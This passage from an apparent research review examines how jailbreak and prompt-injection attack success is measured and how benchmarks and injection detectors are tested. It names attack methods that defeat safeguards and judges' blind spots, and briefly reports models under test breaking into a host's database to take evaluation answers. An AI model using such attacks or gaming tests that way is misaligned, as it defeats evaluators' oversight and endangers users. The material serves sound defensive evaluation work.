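| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
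| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the other. The team read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase but give no help either, which may explain the disagreement. The classifier had passed 40 of the 50, so at least 21 of its successes were only translations. But it wasn't lenient on every attack, since it counted no successes for the fictional scenarios.

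Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, under the StrongREJECT criteria, rewriting scored 64% and the fictional scenario 32%. Rewriting used five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional scenario got a single response. When the team allowed each method at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The limit removed four of rewriting's five starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

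The team also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. With one response per request, none of the judges had found any successes. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text, but a single refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

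These percentages are weak evidence about current products. The models are small, and two of them date from 2023. The team used only 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and does not claim statistical significance. It also had no independent reference labels, so for most responses the study shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right. Qwen3-30B also helped write the persuasion attacks that it later judged, and it scored them at 100% on Vicuna. The gap for translation is still convincing, because it is very large and readers can see its cause in the responses.

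### When two scores can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must measure it validly. The paper illustrates the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on an old one, that would not show the new drug is better.

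They find that mistake in a well-known jailbreak study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 attempts at each request (eight responses under each of 49 settings), and the rival had one. By the formula above, an attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time. The 89% may reflect a better attack, more attempts or both.

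A fair baseline gives the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2, using no jailbreak and a setting that makes the output more random. This produced an attack success rate of 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model and most scored below 60%, though the two studies' judges were not identical.

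A valid test of attack success needs requests that are actually harmful. Some of those 160 requests were not, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. The team found that, of ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline and answering two was fine. Their 83% is therefore a weaker measure of danger, because it includes harmless answers, but it is no weaker as a baseline for jailbreaks tested on the same requests.

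It also requires a judge whose errors fall equally on the things being compared. If α is the true success rate, the expected score is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

In the team's example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. Their measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge catches 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on one system, but 90% and 30% on the other. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't prevent this error. Changing the judge can also reverse which system appears more vulnerable. The team cites one attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

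Applying the two conditions strictly would rule out many published comparisons. The conditions matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a weakness exists, because one verified success is enough to prove that it does.

### How a judge's errors accumulate

Scoring an attack by the best of many responses gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, and researchers try two attacks on the same 200 goals.

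| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses per goal | 1 | 30 |
| Goals with a real success | 40 | 0 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 36 | 0 |
| Goals lost only through the judge's errors | about 3 | about 91 |
| Reported attack success rate | about 20% | about 45% |

Attack B never works, yet it scores more than twice as high as attack A. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly passes at least one of 30 failures is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A judge that repeats its errors on the same few goals would inflate the score less, while an attack that searches for responses the judge wrongly passes could inflate it more.

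Real judges are no better than the invented one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It wrongly passed 5.8% of failures in the first set and 3.9% in the second. Even at 3.9%, if errors were independent, it would pass at least one of 30 failed responses about 70% of the time, making the attack appear to succeed. Overall accuracy hides such problems. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the responses in the second set correctly, but only 64.7% of those it passed were real successes. Labelling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate.

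In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran several attacks on four open-weight models, kept only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful.) In one comparison, an attack that samples very many responses had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

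The paper also concludes that judges do little better than chance, but it tested them on a harder sample than usual. The team discarded everything the first judge had marked safe, including the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from what remained. The result is therefore compatible with Mu's finding that a StrongREJECT judge agreed with people on 89.5% of a more ordinary mix. When an attack fails thousands of times for every success, a judge that only rarely mistakes a failure for a success can still be wrong about most of the responses it flags. Adding more judges does not reliably fix this, because the four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

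Judges can also miss real successes. If the misses are independent, repeated attempts largely make up for them, because a judge that misses half of all real successes will still catch at least one out of five 97% of the time. Repeated attempts don't make up for systematic misses in this way. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same 900 responses and the same instructions, and the share they labelled as compliance with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three smallest judges gave the lowest figures and tended to label an answer "evasive" if it was presented as fiction or history, even when it contained the harmful content.

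On 900 responses from another model, one small judge found no compliance. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them, because most were obvious refusals. Human annotators estimated compliance at about 28% from a small sample. Someone who used the small judge because it was free and repeatable would have certified an unsafe model as safe. Bin Safi proposes reporting how many responses the judge put in each class, which takes no extra work. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance would lead most readers to check the evasions.

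If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, which for attacks becomes

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures wrongly passed) ÷ (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly passed)

If a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed ones as successes, a reported success rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero. In that case, Lee and colleagues calculate, it takes about 200 human-labelled responses to estimate the corrected rate to within a range narrower than 10 percentage points. The error rates must also fit the responses being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labelled examples for several models without justification.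 The correction formula applies to judgements of single responses, so a best-of-30 score needs error rates for the whole procedure of picking and judging.

Human labels also have limits. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component judgements behind that verdict. A single reviewer labelled the remaining 819 responses.

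### Checking what an agent did

AgentDojo uses a program to check what the agent did, because an injection cannot fool such a program. But whoever writes the check must specify the harmful action exactly.

A loose check counts innocent actions as successful attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it used the tool for. An agent that queried a database for its own user could therefore count as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had asked the tool to do, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The benchmark also never placed 39 of its 43 attacks where the agent would read them but still counted those runs as attack trials, a fault that no judge could have fixed.

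A check can also measure an artefact of the test. According to *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), Agent Security Bench counts an injection as successful if the record contains the text that its simulated attacker tool returns when called, so a success means only that the agent called a fake tool. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the attack success rate against GPT-4o on this benchmark fell from 73.58% to 9.25% once the researchers stopped forcing the attacker's tool into the test.

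Checks that are too strict undercount successful attacks. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they examined rely mainly on exact matches, which they argue makes success rates too low. For example, a program that looks for an email to the attacker's address would miss an agent that put the same data in a public folder. Software faults can have the same effect. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts a check that crashes as false, so a bug in the scorer can look like resistance by the agent.

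Programs are also unreliable when the harm lies in the meaning of a text, such as a summary that misleads the user. A model can judge meaning, but it may confuse an agent that obeys an injection with one that quotes it to warn the user. *INFUSE* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to count an attack as successful only if the injected text influences what the agent does, and not if the agent merely notices, quotes or reasons about it. The cut-off for a graded score can be arbitrary. Dziemian and colleagues required more than 7 out of 10 on every criterion, a threshold they took from earlier competitions and did not tune on their own data.

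The better designs combine programs and models, using each for what it does well. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a program first extracts the relevant text, such as the emails sent to one recipient. A model then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer is used. The model is given only the extracted text, so there is less for it to misread, though that text may still contain the attacker's words.

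### What a published score must state

A success rate is usable if a reader can work out what it measured and how wrong it might be, which requires the following information.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker can see and change, which outcomes count as harm, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence |
| Attempts | Attempts and separate searches per goal, the rule for stopping, and the score of unmodified requests given as many attempts |
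| Judge | The exact program, or the model with its instructions and threshold; the number of responses in each class; false positive and false negative rates for each model and attack |
| Model settings | Version, system prompt, randomness and length of output, and any active safeguards |
| Uncertainty | Number of goals, a confidence interval, variation between repeated runs, and the number of human-labelled responses |

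Attack success rates from small tests are more uncertain than they look. If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 goals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%. Even no successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios per group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a large improvement, a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%. More attempts per goal don't make up for too few goals, because the attempts all concern the same requests.

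An adequate report on the recruiting system might read like this, with invented numbers. The attacker controls one CV and knows nothing about the detector. A program counts a success when a planted instruction raises the candidate's score. With one attempt per goal, the attack succeeded on 12 of 200 goals (6%, 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%), and with ten attempts it succeeded on 31 (15.5%, 95% interval 11.1% to 21.2%). The model version, system prompt and randomness setting stayed the same throughout. People checked 300 runs by hand and found that the program had missed 3 of 50 real successes. It had also counted 2 of 250 failures as successes, because scores sometimes rise by chance.

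A false positive rate of 0.8% could produce an apparent success on nearly 8% of the goals after ten attempts. False positives might therefore account for half of the 15.5%, so the firm should have someone check the flagged runs before it compares that figure with anyone else's.

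## How benchmarks are kept up to date

Even a well-reported score covers only the attacks that were in the benchmark at the time. A benchmark becomes less informative as attackers find new methods, developers train on its cases and the best models stop failing it. Maintainers can replace the cases, hide them or keep collecting new ones. Each option either costs money or makes the benchmark less open, and replacing cases makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

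### How a benchmark goes stale

A benchmark that lacks recent attacks can miss a serious weakness. When Fang and colleagues tested their 30 jailbreaks on GPT-5.1, two from late 2023 never worked, but one from October 2025 succeeded on 94% of the requests. Maintainers can't simply keep the latest attacks, though, because one from June 2025 also never worked, while one from October 2024 succeeded on 78%. Leaving out even one or two attacks can also change the results substantially. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, half of the 30 attacks never worked and the average success rate was 9%, but one attack reached 82% and another 51%. Without those two, the average would have been 5% and the benchmark would have missed the model's worst weaknesses.

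Developers can train on published benchmark cases, sometimes by accident, because training data comes largely from the web. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the detector that did best on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The drop is consistent with the public prompts having leaked into its training data, but the new prompts were also harder because they surround a harmful purpose with context, while the public ones mostly state it openly. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

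*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. One detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was perfect on a test that overlapped with public data but zero on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the JailbreakBench list consists of plain harmful and harmless requests with no attack added, so a detector trained to spot injected instructions could score zero without having memorised anything.

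Agents can also come across answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched the logs of its agent evaluations and found several cases of "solution contamination", in which an agent obtains information that reveals the solution.

Repetitive wording makes a benchmark easier to learn and less varied than its size suggests. HiddenLayer, a security company, reviewed public datasets of prompt injections and advised against using the HackAPrompt collection because so many of its prompts try to make a model output the same boastful phrase. A detector tuned on them would mainly learn to recognise that phrase. In AdvBench, more than a tenth of the requests are near-duplicates of others. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the other, so the second request adds almost nothing to the test.

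Attack benchmarks can also saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the best score anyone has achieved. On an attack benchmark, that usually means an attack success rate near zero. Gray Swan's ART benchmark reached that point in about a year. When the benchmark came out in July 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that most agents failed on nearly every tested behaviour within 10 to 100 queries. About a year later, Claude models had nearly perfect scores. A success rate near zero may mean that a model is robust or that the attacks are old, and new attacks are needed to tell which.

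Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 general language-model benchmarks with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ expected sampling error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with chance variation. Suppose the best model resists 98% of attacks and the fifth-best 95%. With 400 test cases the index is about 0.77, which counts as high saturation, but with 10,000 cases it is about 0.26, which counts as low. (The team damps the effect of size by using the square root of the number of cases.)

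By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count is rough, because adjusting for test size in other reasonable ways moved about four-fifths of the benchmarks into a different category, usually a neighbouring one. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly a result of the formula. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two, but the difference could be due to chance. Tests of hacking skill also saturate quickly. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), evaluations meant to last years "are saturated in months".

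Finally, the judge or the models may change while the attacks stay the same. Without the original judge and models, a later team cannot fully repeat the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lost two of its ten chosen models when the company hosting them changed its catalogue. Fang and colleagues had to replace some papers' original judges, including human ones, with GPT-4o.

### New versions, community submissions and hidden tests

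The simplest remedy is to issue numbered versions. Each version stays fixed so that people can cite it, and the next one can add attacks and correct mistakes. The drawback is the wait between versions. MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, then planned version 1.0, with broader support for images, for the first quarter of 2026. The paper on version 1.0 came out in October 2026 and covers only single text prompts. Version 0.7, published in between, set out a way of classifying attacks but was not a benchmark release. Anyone who wanted a current MLCommons score in the summer of 2026 therefore had to use attacks chosen the year before.

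Community submissions give benchmarks more attacks to use, but those attacks need checking. MLCommons invites submissions and combines them with attacks from research papers and practitioners' reports; it invents none of its own. Its team could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because papers define success differently. The team also had to replace prompts that came out broken or incomplete, and it left one attack out of the results because its judge could not score the answers properly. Without such checks, even a very large collection can be unreliable. HiddenLayer advises against using one with 535,000 entries, merged from several datasets, because many prompts labelled harmless are not clearly harmless.

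Hidden test sets address leakage. MLCommons divides the prompts of its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, into a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can tune their models on the practice set, but their scores come from the official set.

There is little evidence that hiding a test keeps it useful for longer. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well their practices keep them useful over time. AILuminate got 75 and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, got 52, while 20 of the 26 got 11 or less. These scores reflect experts' estimates of how much each precaution helps, not how long the benchmarks lasted, and AILuminate shares at least one author with the study. Models improved slowly on the private ARC-AGI puzzles between 2019 and mid-2024, but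 that is only one case. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones and rejected the idea that secrecy helps, but they studied only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the question.

Hiding the test cases stops developers from training on those exact prompts, but it may help less than expected because developers can still learn what kinds of prompts the test uses, and they learn a little more every time they receive a score. McGregor and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how often a developer can run the test. They also recommend hiding the judge, because a developer with access to it could build it into its own product, block every answer the judge would call unsafe and get a perfect score.

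Hidden tests also exclude some of the products that people most want tested. To test a closed model, the maintainers have to send their secret prompts to the company that runs it, which may keep them. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark therefore covers only models with downloadable weights. (Some companies' terms of service may also forbid adversarial testing.)

In version 1.0, MLCommons keeps the attacks private but builds them on 264 harmful requests from the public practice set. A model trained on that set would look safer on the plain requests, which would make its drop in safety under attack look larger than it should. MLCommons plans to switch to the official set.

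Maintainers also have to protect the test material they keep hidden. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the hosting company Hugging Face and took evaluation answers from its database.

### Competitions as a source of new cases

Competitions supply attacks that people have recently used successfully against recent models. The competition behind ART ran for a month in 2025, and almost 2,000 participants produced more than 62,000 successful attacks. The organisers filtered these with a stricter judge and kept up to five per scenario and model, which left 4,700. Dziemian and colleagues kept 2,679 attacks from the later competition on indirect prompt injection, with up to nine per scenario and model.

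The prize money came to about $37 for each attack kept in ART and $15 for each one kept in the later benchmark. These figures exclude the cost of building scenarios, running the models and settling disputes. In the ART competition, an automated judge gave the first verdict, and experts from the British and American AI institutes ruled on appeals.

Gray Swan planned to repeat this competition every quarter but has run it more often. Each round is meant to have new scenarios and the latest models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes, in which participants attack agents inside software that companies deploy.

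A competition's rules influence what it collects, as HackAPrompt's repetitive data shows. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could choose which models and scenarios to attack, so some models and scenarios received more effort than others. A scenario with few successful attacks may be hard to break or may just have attracted little interest.

Sponsorship can also distort scores. After the competition on indirect injection, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The company can use these attacks to fix weaknesses, but it can also train on them. If it later reports a score on the same set, that score may partly reflect access that non-participating companies did not have. New rounds reduce this problem to the extent that their attacks differ from the old ones.

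### Automating the addition of published attacks

Adding a published attack to a benchmark by hand means reading the paper, writing compatible code and checking that the attack performs as reported. Fang and colleagues estimate that attacks often enter test suites weeks or months after publication. Their system, Jailbreak Foundry, gives most of this work to language-model agents, which turn a paper into a program that runs under the same conditions as the benchmark's other attacks. It reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each, with access to the original researchers' code for 22 and only the paper for the other eight.

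The team compared each reproduction's success rate with the one in the original paper. On average, the reproductions scored 0.26 percentage points higher, but this average understates the errors because those in opposite directions cancel out. For example, one reproduction scored 20 points too high and another 16 points too low, yet the mean of those two differences is only +2 points.

The mean absolute gap avoids this by ignoring the direction of each error. It is 18 points for the same two attacks and 5.7 for all 30. (Recalculating from the paper's success rates gives 5.9, because three of the printed differences are slightly wrong.) Six of the 30 reproductions were off by more than 10 points. The small average deviation shows that the system doesn't make attacks much stronger or weaker overall, but the absolute gap is a better guide for ranking the attacks or relying on a particular one.

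Even the small average gap is partly a result of how the system repaired reproductions. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, the system made one more attempt to repair it, but it did nothing comparable for reproductions that scored too high. On the six attacks with the worst shortfalls, the extra attempt improved the mean gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the extra repairs it would probably have been negative.

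Reproduced attacks succeed much more often when the agents have the original code. In a separate test of five attacks, the reproductions averaged 86.3% success with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. When a reproduction exceeds the published result, the agents may have built a stronger attack than the original. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest such gap to more reliable retries. A stronger attack can be a good test, but it isn't a faithful copy.

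The system accounts for only part of the gap. Models give different answers from run to run, papers leave out settings, and the replacement judges may have been stricter or more lenient than the originals.

Automation solves the delay problem for only some attacks. Jailbreak Foundry doesn't yet handle attacks that use images or need access to a model's internals. It also can't add attacks that criminals use but nobody has published. A paper could also contain a prompt injection aimed at the agents that read it, so Fang and colleagues recommend treating papers and code as untrusted input. They leave continuous updating and numbered releases for future work, so Jailbreak Foundry has shown that attacks can be added quickly but has not yet kept a benchmark current.

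### Comparing scores across versions

An updated benchmark is more relevant to today's attacks, while an unchanged one makes it easier to see whether models are improving. Suppose a benchmark for recruiting assistants was released in 2025 and updated with newer attacks in 2026. The maintainers tested one model each year and published an attack success rate of 30% both times. They then ran both models on both versions.

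| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 model | 30% (published) | 60% |
| 2026 model | 10% | 30% (published) |

The full table shows that the newer model does better on both versions and that version 2 is harder. The two published figures alone suggest that nothing changed. A simple conversion between versions could not replace the full table, because the older model's rate doubles on version 2 while the newer model's triples. Halving the newer model's score would give 15% on version 1 instead of the true 10%.

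Scores can still be biased when every model is run on both sets. The newer model's 10% may be low because its developer trained on the old cases. The older model's 60% may be high because the maintainers chose new attacks that had already beaten that model. MLCommons tries to avoid this second bias by excluding any model it used to create or tune attacks, although version 1.0 included one by mistake.

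Comparing results across versions of the MLCommons benchmark could be misleading. The average drop in safety under attack was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of models alone could account for much of the difference. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average drop of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average. If each model counts equally, the average drop for the five larger ones must have been about zero. Testing some of the same models under both versions would show how much the new requests, attacks and judge contributed.

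Models with downloadable weights are best for such repeat tests, because nobody can alter or withdraw a saved copy. The tests still cost money, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are already putting financial pressure on researchers who evaluate leading models. A cheaper option is to keep a fixed set of old cases in each new version and report their scores separately. These scores can continue the old trend while the new cases test current attacks, but the old cases will gradually leak and their scores will approach the minimum.

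### Open or restricted release

Maintainers disagree about how much to publish.

| Material | JailbreakBench | Gray Swan's benchmark, as first released | MLCommons version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or scenarios | Public | Public | Chosen from a public set |
| Attack texts | Public | 95 public, the rest restricted | Restricted |
| Judge | Public | Public | Rules and error rates public, models and instructions restricted |

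The case for openness is that other people can repeat the test, find its mistakes and see exactly where a model fails. JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to release them. HiddenLayer considers public benchmarks essential for transparency, though it refuses to publish its own most dangerous examples. (It also sells testing and protection, so it benefits when customers distrust public data.)

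Maintainers who restrict access want to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the answers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives both reasons for keeping ART's leaderboard private. MLCommons adds that nobody can take back a published result, so it judges each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For this reason, and because its margins of error are still too wide, it doesn't yet publish each model's results by type of harm. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing the results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to do so once its measurements are good enough.

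For attacks that are already public, the risk that developers will train on the answers is a stronger reason to withhold code than the risk of misuse. All the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark come from outside sources, many of them from published research. Jailbreak Foundry can turn a published paper into working code in about half an hour, so withholding the code for such an attack gives little protection against a capable attacker, though it still makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the exact test. The risk of misuse matters much more for new attacks from a competition, because publishing them could give criminals something they don't have.

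The risk of publishing attacks also depends on whether anyone can fix the model. Gray Swan's 95 public attacks all work on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, and on none of the closed models tested, which protects the users of closed models. But MLCommons considers disclosure especially risky for models with downloadable weights, because no company can patch every copy. By that reasoning, the attacks Gray Swan published work on the kind of model that is hardest to fix.

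Controlled access is a reasonable compromise if outsiders use it. Gray Swan gives the full competition data to the British and American AI institutes and will run its complete benchmark for others on request. MLCommons reserves its attacks, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far it mentions only one outside review of its attack code, by one of its member organisations, so the public still has to take much of the benchmark on trust.

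## Testing a defence on kinds of attack it was not trained on

Even a newly updated benchmark contains only attacks that were already known. To predict how a defence will handle new attacks, developers run held-out tests, which use known attacks that they kept out of the training data. The score depends heavily on which attacks they keep out. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), one detector classified every test prompt correctly when the test set was a random tenth of the data. When training left out three types of attack, which then made up most of the test attacks, its accuracy fell to 75.5%.

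### Four ways to hold data back

The recruiting firm could hold back any of the following when it tests its CV detector.

| Held back | The firm tests on | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | A random tenth of its CVs | The detector can handle more CVs of the same kinds from the same sources | Anything unfamiliar |
| A whole dataset | All the CVs from one supplier | The detector can handle another format, topic or writing style | Attacks that work differently from those in training |
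| A whole attack class | CVs with forged notes from a manager, after training only on plain commands | The detector can handle one kind of trick that its training lacked | Every other kind of trick |
| Everything after a date | All the CVs received since January | The detector would have handled the recent past | Rare new attacks, which a good average can hide |

Machine learning models are usually tested on randomly chosen examples held back from training, which works well when future inputs resemble past ones. Attack data are often too repetitive for this method. The prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* came from shared templates, so the randomly chosen test prompts repeated wording from the training data. A perfect score on them is therefore almost no evidence that the detector would catch new attacks.

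Each attack dataset often covers one kind of attack, because teams tend to collect only one kind. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), each test dataset represents one change from the training data. For example, BIPIA represents instructions hidden in documents, and NotInject represents harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Using datasets this way leaves the cause of a failure unclear. A detector that does badly on BIPIA may be unable to spot hidden instructions, or it may only lack training on emails and tables like BIPIA's.

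Training a detector on attacks from before a cutoff date and testing it on later ones is the most realistic of these tests, because formats, topics and tricks all change at once. Repeating the test every month also shows how quickly the detector gets worse. But most attacks that arrive after the cutoff will be of old kinds, and an attack first published in 2026 may have circulated privately for years. A detector built on a recent language model may also have an unfair advantage, because the model's training text can include descriptions of attacks from after the cutoff.

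### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin, a researcher at Zenity, measured how much the choice matters, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and plain harmful requests. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

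A probe gives each prompt a score, and the operator flags every prompt that scores above a threshold. Fomin compared the probes by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

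Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The main probe, which read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training on all the others. (One very small dataset was merged into a similar one, leaving 17.) The AUC fell to 0.912. This means the probe put 4 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order under cross-validation, and 88 in every 1,000 when it had not been trained on the tested dataset.

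The same thing happened with the other language models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, tested dataset left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes looked equally good in cross-validation, but the two built on Qwen models did much worse on unfamiliar data. A buyer relying on cross-validation would have had no reason to prefer any of the four.

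An AUC of 0.912 can still mean many errors at an actual threshold. When the tested dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe at its default threshold caught 71% of jailbreaks and 67% of indirect injections, and it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 3.7%, but also reduced the share caught to 60% of jailbreaks and 53% of indirect injections. At that threshold, the recruiting firm, with 100 malicious CVs in 100,000, would get about 3,700 false alarms and miss nearly half the attacks.

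The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without training on any of them, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, because one probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught only 29%. Nobody could have predicted these results from the cross-validation scores, which were close to perfect for every model that had one.

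Two details of the method affect the size of the gap. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and part of the fall may occur because those scores are not on quite the same scale. But for the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer to read based on performance on the left-out datasets, which makes those results look slightly better than they should. The main finding still holds, because accuracy also fell on individual datasets. On one mixed collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when training included other prompts from the same collection and 69.1% when it didn't.

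Fomin then left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. AdvBench and HarmBench make up that category, and they are similar enough that training on either one helps with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than leaving out one dataset. One set of malicious emails became easier to detect when the other indirect injections were missing from training.

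An attack's category was a poor guide to how hard it was to detect. When only the tested dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, though both are in the category of harmful requests. Holding out "harmful requests" and testing only on AdvBench would give a much higher detection rate than testing only on HarmBench.

### How a detector can learn the dataset instead of the attack

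Six of the 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. Any clue to where a prompt came from is then also a clue to the right answer. All the prompts from Enron, for example, are real office emails from one company, and all are harmless. A probe can do well on them in cross-validation by recognising the company's style, without learning anything about attacks. When training included Enron emails, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of those in the test. When training left them out, it flagged 17.4%. (The two samples were different, so the comparison is approximate.)

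To check whether activations contain such clues, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many more features, each meant to represent one concept. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

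Fomin also took the 50 features with the most influence on one of the probes and measured how much of each feature's weight remained when each dataset in turn was left out of training. For 14 of the 50, leaving out a single dataset at least halved the weight or changed its sign. That count depends on the cutoff, and reasonable alternatives would give anything from 7 to 28. It also doesn't prove that these features cause the gap. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information.

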